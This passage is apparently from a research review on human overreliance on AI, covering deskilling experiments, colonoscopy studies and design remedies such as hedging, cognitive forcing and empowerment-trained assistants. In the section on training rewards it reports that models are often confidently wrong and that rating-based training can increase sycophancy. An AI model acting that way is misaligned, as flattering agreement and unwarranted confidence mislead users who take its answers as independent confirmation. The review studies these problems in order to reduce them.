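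The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. One group answered five questions with AI, and a control group answered them without it. On three further questions, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The control group's panel showed general tips that the AI group never saw, such as eliminating wrong answers. These might have helped a little, though they were fairly obvious. The gap remained when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to equalize the group sizes.

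Adults don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so these experiments are poor evidence of lost skill. Missed practice is a more plausible explanation, especially since one of the three test fractions had already appeared in the practice problems. People who had worked it out by hand may have remembered it. Reduced effort is also plausible, because the researchers had told participants that their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in each of the three experiments.

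Liu and colleagues favour an explanation based on effort. They suggest that once people get used to a task taking seconds, doing it unaided feels harder than it otherwise would. Paying some participants for correct answers on the final test would have shown how much of the gap came from a lack of effort.

### Learning something new

Missed practice should matter most when people are still learning. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. A control group practised without AI, a second group used a largely unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, and a third used an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI,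 the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, which would be about 50 marks if the control group averaged 60. The tutor group did about as well as the control group.

A school that looked only at practice work would have wanted to buy either product. Students who used the tutor did far better in practice, but not detectably better in the exam. Tutors like this may still be a good way to reduce overreliance, because this one helped students while avoiding the harm, but the trial doesn't show that they teach better than ordinary lessons.

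Shen and Tamkin ran a smaller trial with 52 software engineers who were learning to use an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that all of them could search the web and read instructions, and that the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which they would need to do to supervise an AI that writes code.

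The engineers had never known the library, so they couldn't have lost the skill of using it, but they had missed the practice. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, the assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Missing practice can be worthwhile if someone finishes in half the time and spends the rest learning something else, but that didn't happen here. The sample was small, so the true difference could be a good deal smaller or larger than 17 points.

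In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn a type of logic puzzle in which they use five clues to put six objects in order. Their analysis covers 124 people, who solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, worked on more for 20 minutes, and then solved more alone. During the middle period, a randomly chosen control group had no help, while the others could buy hints that each gave the correct position of one object. A hint cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, and a solved puzzle earned one point, worth a few cents.

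The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the control group, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap ones. This order would be expected if hints replace practice, but a gap as large as the one between the control group and the cheap-hint group would appear by chance nearly one time in ten even if hints made no difference. The groups were equally accurate on the final puzzles, though the cheap-hint group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the control group.

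Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for hints did worse afterwards than people who didn't (3.42 objects per minute against 3.86). Like the comparison of answers and hints in the fractions experiment, this one isn't randomised, and people who struggle with puzzles probably buy more hints. To address this, the researchers built a statistical model that accounts for each person's starting ability. In the model, the number of hints someone bought didn't predict how much they improved, but the time they spent working alone before buying one did. Each extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% better final accuracy. Time spent working alone is a reasonable explanation of the other results, but the evidence for it is still a correlation.

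### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Several randomised experiments have found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people did a task with or without an AI assistant, then a follow-up exercise without it. Among less-educated participants, those who had used the AI did modestly better in the follow-up than those who hadn't. More-educated participants did about the same either way. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who had an AI assistant did not score detectably worse on a later test than a control group, although those who more often asked the assistant for complete answers tended to do worse.

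*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar result from a game scored in discs. AI help improved people's play while they had it but made no reliable difference in later rounds without it. The people who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of about −0.3), so their assisted scores would have been a misleading guide to their ability. People who had used the AI also rated their unaided rounds as more successful than the control group rated theirs, although they had not reliably played better, which suggests that asking people whether they have learned something can't replace testing them.

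*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two trials with opposite results. Contractor and Reyes gave an AI assistant to some of their 211 participants and tested everyone under supervision. The assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Within Contractor and Reyes's AI group, people who had asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had asked for text lost them once the AI was taken away.

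Workers can also keep what they learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. Tsipursky reports that during outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement.

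An outage is an unplanned removal test. It has some advantages over a laboratory test because the customers are real and the agents have their usual reasons to try. But much else may be going wrong that day, and an outage doesn't show what the same agents would have learned from another few months of ordinary work.

Many of these studies find a difference between people who get explanations from the AI and people who get finished answers, so the difference is probably real. Most of the evidence for it comes from people who chose how to use the AI. Bastani and colleagues' trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned the kind of help students got. Tsipursky offers a likely explanation of the call-centre result, which is that agents still practise the job when they edit a suggested reply and then read the customer's response, unlike students who copy a solution.

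Older technology also gives some reason for optimism. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They call it an open question whether AI that composes whole answers will do the same.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that professionals get worse after working with AI is still a Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unassisted detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 unassisted examinations from before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Once the centres had the AI, which highlights growths on the screen, the date of an examination determined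 whether it was used. Random dates allow a fair comparison between days with and without AI in the same months, but they don't ensure a fair comparison between the two periods, which is where the fall appears.

The fall was about the same size after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres. On AI days in the second period, doctors found growths in 25.3% of examinations. The AI seems to have added about three points compared with the other days in the same months, but the rate on AI days was still about three points below the doctors' own earlier rate, a difference that could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that trials comparing AI with unassisted doctors overstate the benefit when the unassisted doctors have been using AI on other days.

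The critics' most serious objection is that other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection even if AI had no effect. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

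Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. This time would also help distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor who looks for seven minutes instead of nine will probably see fewer growths without having become any worse at recognising them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to the "deskilling" in their title.

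Margondai and colleagues mention another objection, that other measures of detection did not decline significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of growths found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is nearly the same proportion as the main result, but the estimate was less precise. The number of advanced growths did stay the same, but these are rare and usually larger, so they are harder to miss.

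Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran something closer to a removal test in Norway. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the improvement from the first period to the last.

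So AI helped the beginners while they had it, and neither group seems to have lost or gained anything lasting. But the study had no control group and its periods spanned many months, so any improvement the beginners would have made anyway could have masked some harm. It was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

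The two studies may not conflict. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors get worse without AI only while they are used to having it, and recover later. Their measure also excludes polyps under five millimetres, so it would not show a decline limited to those.

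A three-year study also found no decline. In Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), half the examination rooms at one centre had AI. Doctors who had been good at finding growths before AI arrived maintained a higher detection rate in the rooms without it, and weaker doctors showed no significant change. But every doctor worked in both kinds of room, and the researchers accept in their *Reply to Henry and East*, a response to critics, that this makes it hard to separate the AI's direct effects from any skill doctors picked up by using it. Doctors may also improve over three years without AI. Sánchez searched for direct clinical evidence of lost skill and found only the Polish study.

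The clearest case of people losing a skill involves automation that was not AI. Lenharo describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that when the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In aviation, Margondai and colleagues cite research in which automation left pilots' manual flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A removal test that checked only manual flying would have missed these losses.

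### How long researchers have followed the effects

Researchers have mostly studied short periods of AI use, followed by a test within minutes. The fraction, reading and logic-puzzle experiments all took an hour or less. Among the randomised trials here, Barcaui's had the longest delay before an unaided test, at 45 days, and Contractor and Reyes waited a week. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions one study that followed people for several weeks as they practised with AI. Their accuracy with the AI's help improved immediately, but their accuracy on new items they judged alone straight after using it fell from week to week.

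The studies that cover months or years, like those of the colonoscopy doctors and the accountants, are observational. Nobody has randomly assigned people to work with or without a modern AI system for a year and then tested both groups without it. Such a trial would be hard to run, because the control group would have to avoid tools now on every phone. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether their effects fade within hours or accumulate with daily use. Both could be true, since an effect that fades overnight can still do harm if people use the AI again every morning and keep missing practice.

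### What would count as a pass

Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, and pass the system only if the results rule out a loss that large. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small enough study will nearly always produce one. If a hospital wouldn't tolerate a fall of more than three percentage points in its experienced doctors' unassisted detection rate, the Norwegian results would not pass, because they are consistent with a fall of about five. To rule out a three-point fall from a rate of about 28%, a trial would need roughly 3,500 examinations in each group, even if there were really no fall. It would need more because each doctor's results surely tend to resemble one another. The Norwegian study had just over 1,000 examinations in each period for its experienced doctors.

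The right comparison depends on who is taking the test. Learners should do about as well as people who spent the same time learning without AI. Improvement alone isn't enough, because nearly everyone improves with practice. Experienced workers should also do about as well as they did before, and the control group shows whether their skill would have faded anyway.

The test should be timed to match the situation people need to be ready for. A hospital worried about its AI failing during a morning's work should test its doctors immediately after taking the AI away. In that test, not trying hard enough counts as a failure just as much as lost skill, because a missed growth harms the patient either way. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors could work without the AI permanently should first give them a few weeks to readjust.

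For the school with the algebra tutor, a pass might mean that pupils who used the tutor for a year score, on average, no more than five marks out of 100 below pupils who didn't. Both groups would take an exam without AI at the end of the year and again after the summer holiday, and the limit would apply each time. If pupils' marks typically vary by about 20 either side of the average, ruling out a larger loss would take about 250 pupils in each group, and more if the school assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to use the tutor. Few schools could manage that alone, so several would have to run the trial together, or the supplier would have to run it before selling the tutor.

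## Changing the system to reduce overreliance

Suppose pupils who used the algebra tutor in the trial do much worse in the exam than pupils who didn't. The supplier could change the model that writes the tutor's replies, the tutor's interface, or what pupils know about the tutor. Any of these changes might appear to work merely because it discouraged pupils from using the tutor, so the supplier first needs a way to recognize a real improvement.

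### Telling better judgement from less use

Overreliance falls whenever people use an AI less, and it disappears if they stop using it. People have become better at judging advice only if their acceptance of wrong advice falls more than their acceptance of right advice.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The table shows how the person might respond to three possible remedies.

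| Remedy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap between the two | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (72 of 80) | 70% (14 of 20) | 20 points | 78 |
| A warning that makes her wary of everything | 70% (56) | 50% (10) | 20 points | 66 |
| Questions that make her think before accepting | 85% (68) | 50% (10) | 35 points | 78 |
| A signal that marks the doubtful answers | 90% (72) | 50% (10) | 40 points | 82 |

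All three remedies reduce the share of wrong advice she follows by 20 points, so a developer who measured only overreliance would rate them equally. With the warning, she gets 12 fewer answers right, because she follows less of both the good and the bad advice and is no better at telling them apart. The questions improve her judgement, but her score stays the same. The AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, so a one-point drop in the right advice she follows cancels the benefit of a four-point drop in the wrong advice she follows. Better judgement might still be useful if her job is to supervise the AI, or if the AI gets worse.

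*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies. Its 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice that GPT-4o had written in advance. One group saw the advice unchanged. The second group also saw a reminder to verify it, and the third saw shading over the words the model had been least likely to choose. The fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer. The table shows the law-test results where the participant and the AI had disagreed.

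| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Shading mostly made people follow less advice of either kind. The reminder looks like an improvement, but the evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues judged each remedy by the ratio of the two rates, and chance alone would produce the reminder's result about four times in 100. They made 12 such comparisons, some overlapping, and only this one was significant. None of the remedies significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

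The ratio can also make a remedy look good when it discourages people from using the AI. Someone who followed 4% of the right advice and 1% of the wrong advice would have a ratio of 4, far above that of any group in the experiment, but would hardly be using the AI.

Leaving out the answer had that sort of effect on the jar questions. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken alone. They may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

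### Expressing doubt in words

The simplest change to a model is to have it express uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but".

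On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no hedges were right 33.0% of the time, and people who saw first-person hedges were right 47.8% of the time. On questions the AI got right, the figures were 88.5% and 90.2%. So the first-person hedges made people much less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to follow right advice. The impersonal hedges had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance. People without AI were right 64.7% of the time on the questions the AI got wrong, so even the first-person hedges recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

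The researchers hadn't planned to analyse the right and wrong answers separately, so this result is less firm than the rise in overall accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%, which they had planned to test.

The hedges probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Hedges should therefore help less when people have no easy way to check. The researchers added the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right, so the hedges themselves didn't help people identify the wrong answers. A model that hedged mostly when it was wrong should do better than one that hedged at random.

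The AI's low accuracy also matters, because if it had been right 95% of the time, the same gain on questions it got wrong would have raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. A loss on questions it got right could have cancelled that increase and still been too small for the experiment to detect.

A newer test of numerical and visual signals was less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Some saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw the uncertain words shaded in red. No display significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them.

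People who saw shaded words followed the AI more, unlike Bo and colleagues' participants, who followed it less. They accepted 88.6% of right answers and 57.3% of wrong ones, while people without shading accepted 82.7% and 51.7%. They used the AI more but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Shading marks words that the model was unlikely to choose, which is a poor guide to falsehood because both true and false statements can contain rare or common words.

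The scores for each reasoning step reduced checking. People who saw them clicked a link to a source on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who didn't. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. But the scores may be unreliable, because they came from the model, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

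### Changing what training rewards

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that publicly available models tended not to express uncertainty by default, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were incorrect.

Part of the cause seems to be training on people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the data developers use for this training, people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on these preferences learns to leave out expressions of uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that the same kind of training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people. Sycophancy is especially harmful when the user is already mistaken, because she may take the model's agreement as independent confirmation.

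Developers can reduce the harm from overreliance without changing how people respond to confident answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) calculates the risk by multiplying how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often a model is confidently wrong. The researchers found that people relied on such answers about 65% of the time. They estimated that people would accept a confidently worded wrong answer nearly 10% of the time with GPT-4o, and 40% of the time with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are old now, but the calculation applies to any model. If people stayed just as trusting, halving a model's rate of confident errors would halve the risk.

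Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the rewards to penalize unwarranted certainty. For example, a developer could give one point for a confident right answer, nothing for a hedged one, and minus three for a confident wrong one. A confident answer would then score better on average than a hedged one only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. This works for questions with known answers, but nobody can score advice about a marriage this way. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest collecting human ratings in a way that encourages a better balance between doubt and certainty. They present these ideas as directions for research, so developers would still need to test whether users of the retrained model catch more errors.

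### Training an assistant to leave people more choices

Developers could also train an assistant for a goal other than user approval. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment, meaning how much her next action affects what happens afterwards. The assistant tries to bring her quickly to the points where her choices matter, so it doesn't need to guess what she wants. Myers and others introduced this version of the measure in 2024, and earlier work mostly used simple settings such as grid worlds and video games.

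For a given situation, the measure is

empowerment = H(next action) − H(next action | future)

where H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. The first term is how hard it is to predict what the person will do next. The second is how hard it would still be to tell what she did after seeing how things turned out.

Suppose she has four equally likely options that lead to four different results. Predicting her choice takes 2 bits of information beforehand and 0 bits once the result is known, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four options lead to the same result, predicting her choice still takes 2 bits after the result is known, so her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0. It is also 0 if she would plausibly do only one thing.

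The second term is hard to calculate for a computer program, so Ellis and colleagues used only the first, which is an upper limit on empowerment. A programmer has little empowerment while she writes code that is easy to predict, so the assistant should write that code for her and stop at the next real decision.

To train the assistant, the researchers cut programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest was. At each cut, they trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The version they tested with people used a threshold of one in 16. If each word or symbol had a 90% chance of following the last, a suggestion could contain 26 of them, but it would stop before any word or symbol with a 5% chance.

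Eighteen people compared the empowerment assistant with a baseline, which was the same model without the special training and limited to short suggestions. Each person worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Fourteen preferred the empowerment assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the baseline's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the baseline. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9), though shorter suggestions leave less to delete.

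The study did not measure how well people caught errors or what they could do afterwards without the assistant. In a separate simulation, a language model playing the programmer solved nearly three times as many problems with an assistant trained for empowerment as with one trained more conventionally, but this is weak evidence about people.

Predictable code can also be important. Many programmers forget the same security check, for instance, so a model may assign high probability to code that omits it. Beginners also learn partly by writing routine code, so an assistant that writes it for them could give them more choices in the current program but leave them less able to write later ones. To account for that, the formula's "future" would have to include the programmer's abilities months later.

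### Making people think before they accept

Designers can change the interface without changing the model. "Cognitive forcing" designs, for example, require some thought before a person can accept an answer. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In one forcing design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these designs with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

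When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 48% of answers under the forcing designs matched its choice, compared with 64% under the others. People identified the right ingredient on these questions 27% of the time with the forcing designs, 8% with the others and 49% without AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same under the forcing designs (57%) and the others (56%), so the forcing designs must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions. Similarly, the thinking questions in the invented example improved the person's judgement but left her score unchanged.

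The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a delay. The rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed gave only partial support for answering first.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and notes that doctors can grow tired of alerts.

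Newer assistants often present a plan for a long task before carrying it out, which gives people something else to check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

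People asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people asked about changed steps accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The researchers overstate the result when they conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. In their analysis of accuracy, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. The experiment doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none.

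### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations have a mixed record. In the law-test study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that the results vary because people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they gain from it. In five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the maze unaided.

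Accepting an AI's answer without checking it can look careless but be reasonable. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and checking always reveals and corrects the error. Checking is then worth 5 cents on average. If a person values her time at 10 cents a minute, a 20-second check is worthwhile, but a two-minute check costs 20 cents, so she would sensibly skip it unless the answer were worth more than $2. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, she would skip the 20-second check too. A developer may therefore reduce this behaviour more by making answers quicker to check than by asking people to be careful.

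This also affects how much of a solution an assistant should provide. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and complete solutions reduced it more. A complete solution can be easier to check. Learners, however, may need less than a complete solution. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, a guided tutor that didn't simply hand over answers avoided the harm caused by the unrestricted chatbot. An algebra tutor might do best to give hints while a pupil works and then show every step once she has tried.

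Some kinds of help can also make people worse at catching the AI's errors, as seems to have happened to Shi and colleagues' raters.

### Telling people where the system fails

A general warning is easy to add, but it doesn't help people tell a good answer from a bad one. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers appeared ineffective among 52 mostly young and highly educated people. The study relied on participants' own ratings of trust, correctness and the disclaimer's influence, and didn't check whether they had read the disclaimer. The reminder that Bo and colleagues tested did better, but they doubt that a fixed message would keep working once people got used to ignoring it.

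Telling people how accurate a system is on each subject could work better than giving them one overall figure. Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree on 60 yes-or-no questions about history, where the chatbot is right 54 times, and on 40 about tenancy law, where it is right 16 times. If she knows only that it is right in 70% of their disagreements, her best policy is to follow it every time, which gives her 70 correct answers. If she knows its accuracy on each subject, she can follow it on history and keep her own answers on tenancy law, which gives her 78 without having to spot individual wrong answers.

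Information about an AI system's performance must match categories that users can recognize, and most published test results don't. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that few ordinary users know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for them. They recommend plain summaries of expected performance, education about how AI systems fail, and notices when a model changes. The notices matter because an update may fix a model's answers about tenancy, for example, and users who remember its earlier mistakes would then underrely on those answers.

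People can also learn from their own mistakes, but only if they hear about them. Immediate feedback, combined with payment, seemed to help Shaw and Nave's participants, but it didn't stop the clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues from accepting many wrong recommendations. Outside an experiment, someone would have to find out which answers were wrong before giving feedback.

### Users often prefer the less demanding version

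Many of these remedies make a product less pleasant to use. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". All three remedies in Bo and colleagues' experiment, even the reminder, made people rate the advice as less helpful. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study thought questions about changed steps were more helpful than questions about assumptions, although people who answered the questions about changed steps missed more errors. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

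A company that releases whichever version users prefer will therefore tend to discard designs that help them catch errors. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the company compares versions on satisfaction and repeat use. If it also measured how often users catch errors, it would at least see what it was losing, though it would still have to accept a less popular product to keep those designs.

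Reducing overreliance doesn't have to make people like a system less. Most people in Ellis and colleagues' study preferred the assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less for them. Kim and colleagues' impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's desire to use the system, although their benefit was smaller and less certain. A model that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong would also annoy people less often than one that hedged on half its answers.

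An organization that pays for its employees' mistakes has more reason than an individual to buy an AI product that takes more effort to use. But it also pays for its employees' time. If a clerk reviews 200 AI answers a day, a 30-second wait before each one takes 100 minutes. Limiting the wait to the 20 riskiest answers would reduce this to ten minutes, but the firm would have to identify those answers and plant errors among the other 180 to find out whether the clerk was still checking them.
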